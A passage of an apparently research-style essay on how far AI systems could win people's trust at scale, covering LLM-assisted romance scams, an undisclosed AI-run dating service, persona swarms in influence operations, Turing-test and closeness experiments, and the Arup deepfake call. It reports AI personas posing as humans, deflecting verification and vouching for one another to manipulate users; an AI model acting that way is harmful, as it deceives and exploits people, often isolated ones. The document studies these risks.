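However, the minutes spent with a machine need not come out of social time. They might replace television, or the hour before sleep when nobody else is awake, and then no human loses anything. The evidence from Spanish migrants suggests that people with few others to choose from have the most room for a new close partner. If that is right, a machine would most easily become close to isolated people and would find it hardest with the well connected, who tend to have more influence.

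A relationship with an AI persona may also take less mental effort than a human friendship, even though it takes no less time. A persona that never falls ill, moves house or quarrels with its family gives its user less to keep track of.

Influence doesn't always require a close relationship. People spend about three hours a year with each of the 135 contacts outside their two closest layers, who include the accountant, the doctor, and the former colleague who hears about jobs. Their trust in these contacts is mainly cognitive. There is less competition for places in this outer group, and a capable machine could plausibly take one without displacing a friend.

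## What does an AI gain by keeping thousands of relationships at once?

An AI system can give people far more time than a person can, because its operator can run another copy of the model for each conversation. It could spend 20 minutes with each of 10,000 people on the same evening, though each of them would still have only so much attention to give. The system could also store every exchange, wait months for a reply, write in each person's language and apply what it learns from one person to the rest.

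Most of the evidence comes from fraudsters and propagandists who used language models as tools and collected whatever money or influence resulted. These cases are therefore good evidence of what scale makes possible, but weaker evidence about an AI system acting for itself.

### Hours, patience and languages

At 20 minutes a day, it would take 600 days to reach Hall's figure of 200 hours for a close friendship. An AI cannot reduce the hours, because the other person has to spend them too. But it can carry on 10,000 friendships at the same time over those 600 days, while one person would need about 1,000 years of full-time work to do the same.

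Waiting is also easy for an AI. A human friend may resent a long silence, but software does nothing between messages, so a contact who disappears for six months takes no effort in the meantime. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could also end a silence itself. When a participant had not written for a while, a second model assessed whether the person had signed off or seemed open to more talk, and the agent sent a light check-in only in the second case. The researchers built it for a week-long experiment in which it posed as a human.

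Because an AI system has unlimited time, each hour it spends with someone means less. When a woman gives a new acquaintance 20 minutes a day, she has less time for other people, so he can infer that she values him. Her time is a costly signal, a sign that people believe because faking it would mean giving up too much. An AI system gives up nothing by talking to one more person, so a user who knows this can infer little from its attention. An AI that doesn't disclose what it is can still appear to value its partner, because the partner assumes its time is limited.

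Speaking more languages widens the pool of possible contacts. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that language models let scam workers write fluently to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Fluency supplies only part of a shared background, since it doesn't provide family or local ties.

### The cost of 10,000 conversations

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose that a system keeps 10,000 relationships and sends 20 replies a day in each. For every reply it reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and past conversation, and writes 100. Prices differ between models and change often, so take 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written as an illustration. One reply then costs

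10,000 × 2/1,000,000 + 100 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.021 dollars

Twenty replies cost 0.42 dollars, and 10,000 relationships cost 4,200 dollars a day.

A person who spends 20 minutes a day on each relationship can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift. The same work would therefore take about 417 people on duty every day, or a staff of about 583 if each works five days a week. At $0.42 per relationship, the AI does one worker's daily share for $10.08.

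Reading accounts for 95 per cent of the cost, so the total depends mostly on how much past conversation the system rereads. If both sides write 100 tokens per message, a relationship adds 4,000 tokens a day. Even if none of them were instructions, 10,000 tokens would cover only the last two and a half days. A year of conversation comes to 1.46 million tokens. Storing it costs almost nothing, but rereading it all before every reply would cost about 58 dollars a day for each relationship.

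| Tokens read per reply | Cost per relationship, per day | Cost of 10,000 relationships, per day | Cost of one worker's share, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 | $2.40 |
| 10,000 | $0.42 | $4,200 | $10.08 |
| 100,000 | $4.02 | $40,200 | $96.48 |

In the last row, the machine costs about 12 dollars an hour, close to a low wage in a rich country. Many providers charge less for text a model has just read, which would reduce the larger figures. Still, to keep thousands of relationships at low cost, a system has to work from summaries and selected excerpts, so its memory is limited to what they include.

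### Why scam compounds still used people

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which organised gangs befriend strangers online, build an emotional bond over weeks or months, and then steer them into fake investments. People held in compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked, do much of the work. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers and 30 were managers, smugglers, money launderers and other senior staff.

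The researchers mapped one division of a scam operation in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that its personnel department confirmed. Of about 300 staff, 87 per cent made first contact with scam victims or built trust with them. This work is text-based and largely scripted, so it looks easy to automate. The paper's summary applies the 87 per cent to scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for that.

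From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish drafts, translate, and compose replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 per cent reported trials of further automation, such as one worker answering several victims at once with a model's help. The researchers heard of no system that built a victim's trust from start to finish without a human. Insiders said the main reason was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

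The calculation above makes this plausible. A gang that pays no wages may well feed, house and guard a worker for less than 10 dollars a day, and a worker who handles 40 conversations instead of 24 does work that would cost 16.80 dollars with a model. But the interviews ended in 2025, and the comparison would reverse if models became much cheaper or if police raids made compounds more expensive to run. Low-level workers may also not have known what their managers would pay for a model.

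Even where cost is no obstacle, the gangs reserve the final stage for their most skilled people. Once a victim trusts the persona, workers hand the conversation to these specialists, who get the money. The handover works because the victim's relationship is with the invented character, so whoever writes that character's messages can use it. An AI could take over a persona's relationships in the same way.

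The gangs also drop people quickly. One trafficking survivor said workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, because building trust takes so much labour. An AI system has less reason to drop anyone, since someone who needs one reply a week costs about 1.10 dollars a year at the prices above. It could keep people who are doubtful or slow to reply on its list until something changed.

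However, an AI that can replace a partner for a few cents may be less trustworthy, because it loses very little if it cheats and the partner leaves.

### An automated dating service

By 2026 at least one operator had automated the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude, Anthropic's language model, played the personas behind most of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages.

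That comes to about 169,000 messages a day, close to the 200,000 in the calculation above. At the same cost per reply, the two weeks would have cost about 50,000 dollars, or 2 dollars a person. Anthropic does not report what the studio paid for its access, which it bought through resellers. The income came from the users, who paid to keep sending messages after using up a quota.

The studio still needed real people to make the apps seem genuine. It recruited them mainly to make live video calls and follow users on social media, and mixed them into the feed, one for every three personas. The personas had instructions to deflect requests for calls or photos.

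Some users evidently confided in their matches, since Anthropic found exchanges in which they disclosed serious illness or acute distress. It gives no figures for how long people stayed, how much they spent or how far they trusted the personas. The volume is therefore good evidence that one small company can hold tens of thousands of conversations, but it doesn't show how many of them became relationships.

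### What one conversation can teach the next

Human professionals pool experience too. A doctor, for example, treats today's patient better because of a thousand earlier ones. A system with thousands of contacts can do it much faster. Suppose it tries one opening line on 5,000 strangers and another on 5,000 more, and gets replies from 5 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second. If the lines worked equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100, so the system could adopt the second line the next morning. Someone who approached ten strangers a week would need about 19 years to collect the same evidence.

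There is little public evidence of such pooling, and in the two cases here the operators were learning technique. Some of the scam insiders said that managers collected the language-model prompts that had worked best and distributed them to workers. The dating studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. This would show an operator which behaviour arouses suspicion, though Anthropic does not report that the studio used it that way.

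An AI would gain more from pooling what people reveal about themselves and each other than from refining its technique, but pooling would also pose a greater risk to trust. Suppose a companion app learned from one user that her firm was about to cut jobs, and warned another user who worked there. The second user would be grateful, but the first would have good reason to feel betrayed. Human go-betweens face the same choice and rely on tact. If a system shared what it heard, users would stop confiding in it, and if it kept every conversation separate, it would gain only in technique.

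### A broker with 10,000 contacts

Most contacts of a popular AI system would be strangers to one another, which would put the system in the position Burt found so profitable. Ten thousand people form nearly 50 million pairs, while 150 people form about 11,000, and many of those 150 already know each other. A system that knew what each of its contacts needed could introduce a retired engineer in Turin to a student in Lagos who has a question about bridges, and both might be grateful to it.

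The Medici's followers had no other way to reach the elite, though, while an app's users can telephone, search the web or open a rival app. An AI system would therefore gain most as a broker between groups that can't easily reach each other, perhaps because they share no language. Even then, an introduction is worth little unless the person receiving it respects the one who makes it.

The dating studio was a crude broker. Its users met its workers in its feed, and it paid the workers for each message and call. In another operation that Anthropic describes, the operators took over a position that a human had built. They cloned a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. An impostor who copies an identity immediately gets the trust that its owner spent years earning, and keeps it until someone notices.

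### Networks of invented people

Many personas can also support one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of cooperating AI agents that manipulate opinion by imitating how people behave together. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Africa, builds on their work to define a swarm as several agents that keep up identities or roles over time, act on shared information, adapt to responses, and pursue a common aim with some independence. Ordinary networks of automated accounts lack this persistence and adaptation. The paper concludes that the components exist, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

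An AI running many personas can try to gain trust by having them vouch for each other. Someone who doubts one account may believe five others that seem to confirm what it says. These invented friends risk nothing, unlike the friends who guaranteed an exiled Florentine's conduct and stood to lose money. The personas' support only works on people who think they are independent humans.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early network of this kind, an influence service for hire. Claude maintained a political persona for each account and decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the service aimed to last rather than go viral, and that it promoted moderate views for or against European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

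Operators in later cases also planned for the long term. Some in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. OpenAI also describes a planning document for trustworthy personas with a daily life, whose accounts would interact with each other in ways that seemed spontaneous. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) found AI-generated commentators and imitations of real ones discussing world affairs, mostly in English and Spanish. They could not establish who ran the accounts or whether the accounts were connected, and they thought advertising income was a likely motive for some.

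| Operation | Size | Response from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Influence service for hire (Anthropic, 2025) | Over 100 accounts | Interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| French advertising agency (Anthropic, 2026) | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Little for most of its 8,913 or more articles, in about 20 languages |
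| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic, 2026) | About 1,000 X accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| AI commentators (Sadek and Turner, 2026) | Over 300 accounts and channels | Views and subscribers, some of whom asked questions |

The political networks mostly failed to find an audience. The dating apps probably did better because their users were looking for company, whereas a persona on X has to win the attention of people who came for something else. In the 2026 operations, Anthropic found that content had its widest genuine reach when state media carried it, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic. These outlets already had audiences, and a language model only helped to write for them. The sample is biased towards failure because Anthropic can see operations while they are still preparing material, and it shut some down before they gained a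 following. A successful network might also escape notice.

Large networks also depend on companies that can shut them down. Anthropic banned the accounts behind each of its cases, and more than 200 of the YouTube channels that Sadek and Turner identified were gone by the time they published. One company's decision can end thousands of relationships in an afternoon, which can't happen to a person's friendships. Reusing a persona also makes a network easier to spot. One AI commentator appeared on 154 channels and became a meme.

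### Remembering the right thing

To keep thousands of relationships, a system has to remember each person well enough that none of them feels anonymous. On standard tests, this problem looks nearly solved. LoCoMo, a test from 2024, asks questions about ten long conversations held over many sessions. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives the original scores as 32.1 per cent for GPT-4-turbo, 41.4 per cent for the best system that looked up past messages, and 87.9 per cent for humans. *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 90.6 per cent for a memory system running on a small model. The gain is large, but developers report such scores for their own systems and may not mark answers in the same way as the original test, so these systems have not necessarily overtaken humans.

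When a system is asked about the past, however, it doesn't have to judge whether the past matters, as a friend does. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten real relationships between people and an AI companion, with 27,218 messages over as many as 120 days. Only 3.4 per cent of people's messages depended on something from earlier. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would send about five of these a week.

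When messages did refer back to something outside the current exchange, the median distance was 2,157 messages. A system that looked only at recent messages found the one it needed 95.9 per cent of the time overall, but 2.2 per cent of the time when it was far back. Such a companion will seem attentive on most days but fail to recall important events its user described months earlier, such as a funeral.

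The systems also barely beat chance at judging whether a message called for mentioning the past. When the researchers relabelled the same earlier messages as "memories", models mentioned the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it. Systems that built a profile of each person from the conversation tended to add traits the person had never shown. Behnam and colleagues give the example of a companion that congratulates a user on a job she was unsure about. That mistake could do more harm than forgetting, because the companion is confidently wrong about how she feels.

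AI systems also have trouble following changes in a person's life. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory configurations and found that a system could recover a person's current and earlier circumstances without being able to trace how one became the other. When systems failed, the evidence was available ten times as often as it was missing, so more storage would not have helped much. Behnam and colleagues also cite HorizonBench, a test in which all 25 models tended to choose what a person used to prefer over what that person prefers now.

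The persona has to stay consistent too. ANCHOR, another cited test, ran 2,008 conversations with 27 companion personas and found 44.4 per cent accuracy in tracking how things developed over time. Recall of the user's state was near chance under all three memory designs.

People forgive some of these errors. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built worked from a summary of each day and the last 20 messages, and at times it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again. Participants readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful that day. But these relationships lasted a week, and the same excuse would be less convincing from a friend of two years. The scores also come from many different models, some already old, and newer ones may do better.

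### Many contacts, few bonds

A system may have thousands of contacts but be close to very few of them. The ten people in Behnam and colleagues' data used the same kind of companion and chose how much time to spend on it.

| Users | Messages in all | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four lightest | 656 | 2.4% |
| Four in the middle | 6,692 | 24.6% |
| Two heaviest | 19,870 | 73.0% |

Ten people, all of whom agreed to release their conversations, are too few to predict what 10,000 would do. But the companion was available to all ten at any hour, so the difference between the two who returned nearly every day and the one who wrote on only nine days was due to the users themselves.

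The dating apps seem to have produced mostly contacts rather than relationships. Their personas sent the average user about 94 messages in two weeks. The heaviest companion user exchanged about 133 messages with the companion on each day of use. If the companion sent half of those, it sent about as many messages in a day and a half as the dating personas did in two weeks.

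## How much trust can an AI win when people take it for a human?

In short text conversations, people now mostly fail to notice when their partner is an undisclosed AI. Two experiments have measured how close people feel to such a partner after 15 minutes and how much they trust it after a week.

### Telling humans from machines

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, both hidden, and has to say which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version, in which each participant had five minutes with one partner. Participants judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent of the time. They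 judged real humans to be human only 67 per cent of the time, so people looking for machines also mistake many humans for them.

Turing's original game is harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once for up to five minutes. In a later round, another 205 online recruits played for 15 minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 per cent if they were guessing. In the table, a persona means instructions describing the kind of person the model should play.

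| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online recruits, 5 minutes | Online recruits, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with a persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

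Interrogators did worse than chance at telling GPT-4.5 with a persona from a human. Jones and Bergen explain that people compare each partner with their own idea of a human and their own idea of a machine, and a model can match their idea of a human better than a real human does. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. The human players had no persona, and might have been judged human more often with GPT-4.5's instructions. As people's ideas about how machines talk change, the rate at which models pass as human could rise or fall without any change in the models.

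The persona made a large difference. Without one, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it was told that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so. This was a limitation for an AI system acting on its own behalf, since a person had to write the persona, though newer models may not need that help.

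More time did not make interrogators reliable. LLaMa, the only language model in both rounds, fooled 65 per cent of online recruits in five minutes and 56 per cent in fifteen. The extra time may have helped a little, but the drop is small enough to be chance, and even with fifteen minutes interrogators did no better than guessing. Those who knew about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the others. Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, which models handle well. Saying something strange to the partner worked better, but few tried it.

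A shared background helped judges only somewhat. The students did better than the online recruits, possibly because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots. But they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two times in three. The researchers had given the models some of the students' common knowledge, such as which psychology courses were on offer. A smaller language community offered no clear protection either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. Judges got 17 of 36 games right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in three. That is chance level, but 36 games are too few to rule out that Finns can spot the machine two times in three.

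People were slightly better at spotting bots in the largest sample. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with one partner each. When the partner was a bot, they recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

All these players knew they might be talking to a machine. Someone who gets a message from a new acquaintance usually isn't thinking about that, so the tests probably overstate how often people would notice a machine in ordinary life. But the players had nothing to lose by being wrong, and a person about to lend money might check more carefully.

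### Fifteen minutes with a stranger

People who take a machine for a human may still feel nothing for it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies of whether they warm to it. The studies ran in spring 2024 with 492 students in Germany, aged 18 to 35.

Each student answered eight questions in writing and, after each one, read their partner's answer to it. The questions came from the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists use to bring strangers closer by having them reveal more and more about themselves. Some students got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. The exchange took about 15 minutes.

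The students believed that the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the answers beforehand. Six people had written the human answers in a laboratory. Google's language model PaLM 2 had written the others in February 2024, under the names of six invented students. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. The table gives the choice as a score from 1 to 9.

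| What the researchers told participants | Questions | Closeness when AI wrote the answers | Closeness when humans wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | Small talk | 3.82 | 4.33 |
| Partner is human | Personal | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Partner is an AI | Personal | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After personal questions, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the humans (p = 0.028). After small talk, they felt closer to the humans, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.091). Averaged over both kinds of question, they felt equally close to both.

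The AI led on personal questions partly because the humans did poorly. The procedure is based on the idea that personal questions bring people closer than small talk does, yet participants felt less close to the humans after personal questions than after small talk. The AI's score of 4.48 is barely above the 4.33 that humans reached with small talk, and it is below the middle of the scale.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it revealed more. A program that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life gave the AI's personal answers a score of 38.0, against 32.3 for the humans'. Participants who read more revealing answers felt closer to the partner and revealed slightly more in return. This fits the idea that people hold back with strangers because a stranger may react badly or misuse what they hear. The AI took no such risk, since the student it described was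 invented, but participants had no way of knowing that. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it compares only six AI characters with six humans, and how much the partner revealed accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in closeness.

In the second study, the researchers gave 170 new participants the personal questions and told them all that their partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. Their closeness averaged 3.72, compared with 4.17 for first-study participants who answered the same questions and believed their partner was human. They also wrote less, about 182 words in total versus 198. Their closeness still rose by about one point over the exchange, compared with 1.2 points among those who believed their partner was human. The AI label therefore reduced closeness but did not prevent it, and other experiments on labels support this to varying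 degrees.

The table's last row, calculated from the published averages, suggests that the AI's lead disappeared when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. According to the paper's subtitle, the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". But the study is too small to be sure of this, and its test of whether the label changed the AI's lead found no significant effect (p = 0.155).

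Closeness is also different from trust. Participants played a trust game for real money after the exchange, but 47.4 per cent sent the maximum, so the researchers could not compare the partners and left the game out of their analysis. The study is therefore evidence about the beginnings of affective trust, but not about whether a participant would take a risk on an AI more readily than on a human. It also could not measure the effect of being listened to, because nobody could respond to what a participant had written.

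### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues told 32 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each of them to exchange texts with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually the AI agent described earlier, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a human from the researchers' university who had received six hours of training. Both partners followed the same plan for the week, adapted from scammers' playbooks but limited to friendly conversation.

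Of the 32 volunteers, 22 finished. They rated both partners on three questionnaires, two about trust and one about how connected they had felt. The AI's overall score was higher (p = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker on reliability (p = 0.076). We would expect this pattern if a week of friendly chat builds emotional trust faster than trust in a partner's reliability, since the partners had little occasion to keep or break a promise. With only 22 people, however, the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

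On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46 per cent agreed when the AI asked and 18 per cent when the human did. This is the more interesting result because it measures something people did, but the percentages represent about ten people and four people. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of those four also agreed when the AI asked, which the paper does not report. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if all four did, and about 18 times in 100 if none did. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred the AI's app.

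Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI rather than the human. Several praised it for listening and being positive, and one called its company "almost addictive". The trust may have come from more conversation, better conversation, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because an AI that is always available will usually get more of people's conversation.

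Both experiments compared an AI with ordinary people making a modest effort. Gressel and colleagues' human partners worked on the chats as part of their jobs, had nothing to gain from being liked, and lacked the months of practice that professional scammers have, as the paper acknowledges. Kleinert and colleagues' human partners answered a stranger's questions without trying to make a friend. A good salesman, a priest or a senator's aide might have done better than the AI.

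The participants were also easier to win over than strangers on the internet would be. The rules required them to keep talking every day, whereas a real stranger could have stopped replying on the first evening. Ten people withdrew for lack of time or interest, and some of them may not have liked their partners. The university had arranged the introductions, and participants could reasonably assume that it would not let anyone in its study come to harm, so they may have installed an app partly because they trusted the university.

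### Spotting the machine afterwards

At the end of the week, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Of the 22 participants, 20 picked correctly. Some had doubted during the week that the partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, and one had asked outright whether an AI was writing the replies. Nearly all of those who had doubts had decided that the partner was human.

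Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct answers to hindsight bias, in which people who learn the truth reinterpret oddities they had explained away. That would account for participants feeling that they had known all along, but it does not fully explain why they were right. If the two partners had been indistinguishable and everyone had guessed, the chance of 20 or more correct answers would have been about 6 in 100,000. The AI's messages must have contained signs that people could recognise once they thought to look, perhaps including the patience and good humour that had made them like it.

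This result seems to conflict with the Turing tests, whose interrogators knew from the start that one partner was a machine and still couldn't identify it. But the interrogators had at most 15 minutes, while the volunteers had a week of messages to look back on. The Turing tests also used different models, and their human partners were trying to prove that they were human. If the extra material explains the difference, an undisclosed AI would become easier to identify as a relationship went on, and staying undetected would depend more and more on the other person never seriously asking whether it was an AI.

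### How far a week goes

Seven days at 15 minutes a day is an hour and three quarters. Even if participants spent three times as long, they would have had about five hours with the AI, and Hall estimates that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60. The evidence that a machine can make as good a first impression as an ordinary human is fairly strong, since it comes from several research groups, in three languages, with different models. All of those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to converse worse.

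There is no comparable evidence about longer relationships. None of these experiments lasted more than a week or put much at stake, and none recorded what the AI did when it had a reason to betray its partner. A longer relationship would also require the AI to keep its persona consistent for more than a week, which the systems in the last section often failed to do.

Romance-baiting shows that such bonds are possible in principle. Some victims gave their savings to a character they had, for the most part, never seen. But humans wrote most of the messages, and even they sometimes had to appear on a video call when a victim wanted proof.

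## Can synthetic voice and video replace meeting in person?

Scam gangs used to need a real person to appear when a victim asked for a video call. A system that can generate a face and voice removes that need, but people may get more than these from meeting in person. Someone who meets a new partner in person also has the partner's full attention, knows that the partner made the effort to come, and learns that the partner exists. A phone or video call takes little effort, and the caller may be reading email at the same time. Until recently, a live call did at least show that the caller was human.

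Much of what people learn from each other's faces and voices is about character. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* (Nieken and Reuscher, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that letting people talk before a game in which they could exploit each other raised cooperation by 40 per cent on average. One of those studies attributed 73 per cent of the benefit to players' ability to judge who was likely to cooperate, and the rest mainly to their promises. People's movements, gaze and breathing also synchronise during conversation, which signals rapport, according to *Physiological and Behavioral Response Differences Between Video-Mediated and In-Person Interaction*.

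### What phone and video lose

In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (2002), Bos, Olson and colleagues had 66 groups of three strangers play 30 rounds of a game called Daytrader. In each round, every player had 30 tokens, worth a cent each. Tokens invested privately doubled, while tokens put in a group fund tripled and were split equally among the three players, so a player got back only one token for each one they put in the fund.

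| Players who put all 30 tokens in the fund | Each contributor ends with | Each player who keeps the 30 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90 | – |
| Two | 60 | 120 |
| One | 30 | 90 |
| None | – | 60 |

Each player earned more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others did, but all three were better off if everyone contributed. Every five rounds, the top earner also won a bonus of 90 tokens. Players who had invested identically split the bonus, so a player who held back a single token in one round could win all of it.

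The groups could talk after every fifth round, either in person or by video, phone or text chat. Groups that used text earned significantly less than the others, and earnings did not differ significantly among the other three. But groups that met in person cooperated at a high level from the start, while phone and video groups took longer to get there. Cooperation in the phone and video groups also fell further between discussions, when one player broke an agreement and the others retaliated.

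Good video did no better than cheap telephones, even though the researchers had placed cameras, screens and microphones so that players could nearly make eye contact and could tell who was talking to whom. If that holds generally, a voice gives a machine most of what it lacks in text, and a convincing face adds little. But the players knew the voices they heard were human. They were also mostly students who had never met and were not allowed to chat about themselves. In a companion experiment, strangers who got acquainted online before playing, even by text, trusted each other nearly as much as those who had met in person.

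Newer experiments also find little loss of trust on live video. Nieken and Reuscher had 68 teams of three talk for five minutes, half in person and half by video. Each member then decided privately how many pieces, up to 12, to contribute to a joint task. Each piece earned every member of the team 6 points, but a member who contributed x pieces lost x² points. A purely selfish member would contribute 3 pieces, while the team did best if everyone contributed 9. Teams contributed an average total of 18.65 pieces after meeting in person and 17.03 after meeting by video, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.338).

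Members who met looked into each other's eyes for 11.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for those who did not. Of the 33 people who gave exactly 9 pieces, 73 per cent had met their team in person. This hints that meeting helps, but teammates influence each other's choices, so these 33 people provide less evidence than 33 independent people would. The comparison probably understates the value of an ordinary meeting, because those who met sat behind partitions and saw only each other's upper bodies.

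Brucks and Levav randomly paired 602 people in a laboratory, and 1,490 employees of a telecommunications company in five countries, to think up ideas in person or by video. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reported that pairs on video produced fewer creative ideas but were at least as good at choosing the best one. Norton's *Do zoom meetings kill creativity?* (2022) reported that they also showed as much trust in each other as pairs who met. The sample was large, but inventing uses for a Frisbee gives partners little reason to cheat each other, so the task is a weak test of trust.

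To build trust, though, the face on the screen may have to respond. In *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions* (Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues, 2023), participants played the trust game with a member of the research team in person, on a live video call, and opposite a recording that the researchers tried to pass off as live. Participants invested about as much on the live call as in person, and less with the recording. Only 20 people remained in the analysis.

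### Asking a stranger for a favour

Meeting in person matters far more when people need something from a stranger. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 26 students each approached ten strangers on a university campus and asked them to fill in a questionnaire, while another 19 students each emailed the same request to ten strangers.

| Request | Medium | Average number the requester expected to agree | Average number who agreed |
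|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a questionnaire | In person | 5.08 of 10 | 7.15 of 10 |
| Fill in a questionnaire | Email | 5.53 of 10 | 0.21 of 10 |
| Edit a document unpaid | In person | 4.43 of 7 | 5.43 of 7 |
| Edit a document unpaid | Email | 4.10 of 7 | 2.43 of 7 |

The often-quoted claim that asking in person works 34 times as well as email comes from the first experiment. The averages imply about 186 agreements out of 260 in person and 4 out of 190 by email. With only 4 agreements by email, the ratio is very imprecise, and many of the emails probably went unread. In the second experiment, the researchers counted only people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar, and asked them to edit a document for free. Among these people, who were at least paying attention, asking in person worked about 2.2 times as well as email.

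Those asked in person also said they trusted the requester more (5.66 against 4.37) and would feel more uncomfortable refusing (3.35 against 2.98). They gave these ratings after answering the request, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Either way, some of the advantage of asking in person comes from embarrassment. People may feel less awkward refusing a machine, even one with a pleasant voice.

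Asking in person also works better between friends. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a follow-up in which participants asked friends to proofread half a page. Requests by phone or video were 86 per cent more effective than email, and requests in person 67 per cent more effective than phone or video, according to the National Association of Realtors. Together these figures make asking in person about three times as effective as email, although they come from separate experiments.

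An AI system can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages. At the rates in the first experiment, it would need about 340 emails to get as many agreements as one student got from ten conversations, and sending them would cost very little. This works if any stranger will do, but not if the system needs the consent of one particular official, who will ignore further messages after reading the first.

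### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had doubts but set them aside and joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, as instructed on the call. The transfers totaled HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post.

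The Arup employee was the only real person on the call. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had imitated the others using video and audio from YouTube. The videos were recordings and did not respond to him. He discovered the fraud when he raised the transfers with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Dezeen also quoted Arup as saying that nobody had broken into its internal systems.

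As with the cloned activist's account, the fraudsters exploited trust that someone else had earned, and they needed it only long enough to give orders. The victim's apparent colleagues seemed to confirm the request, much as invented people on social media vouch for one another. The secrecy also gave him a reason not to tell anyone else about the payments. Any question he asked the chief financial officer would have gone unanswered, and people may be slow to question a superior in front of others.

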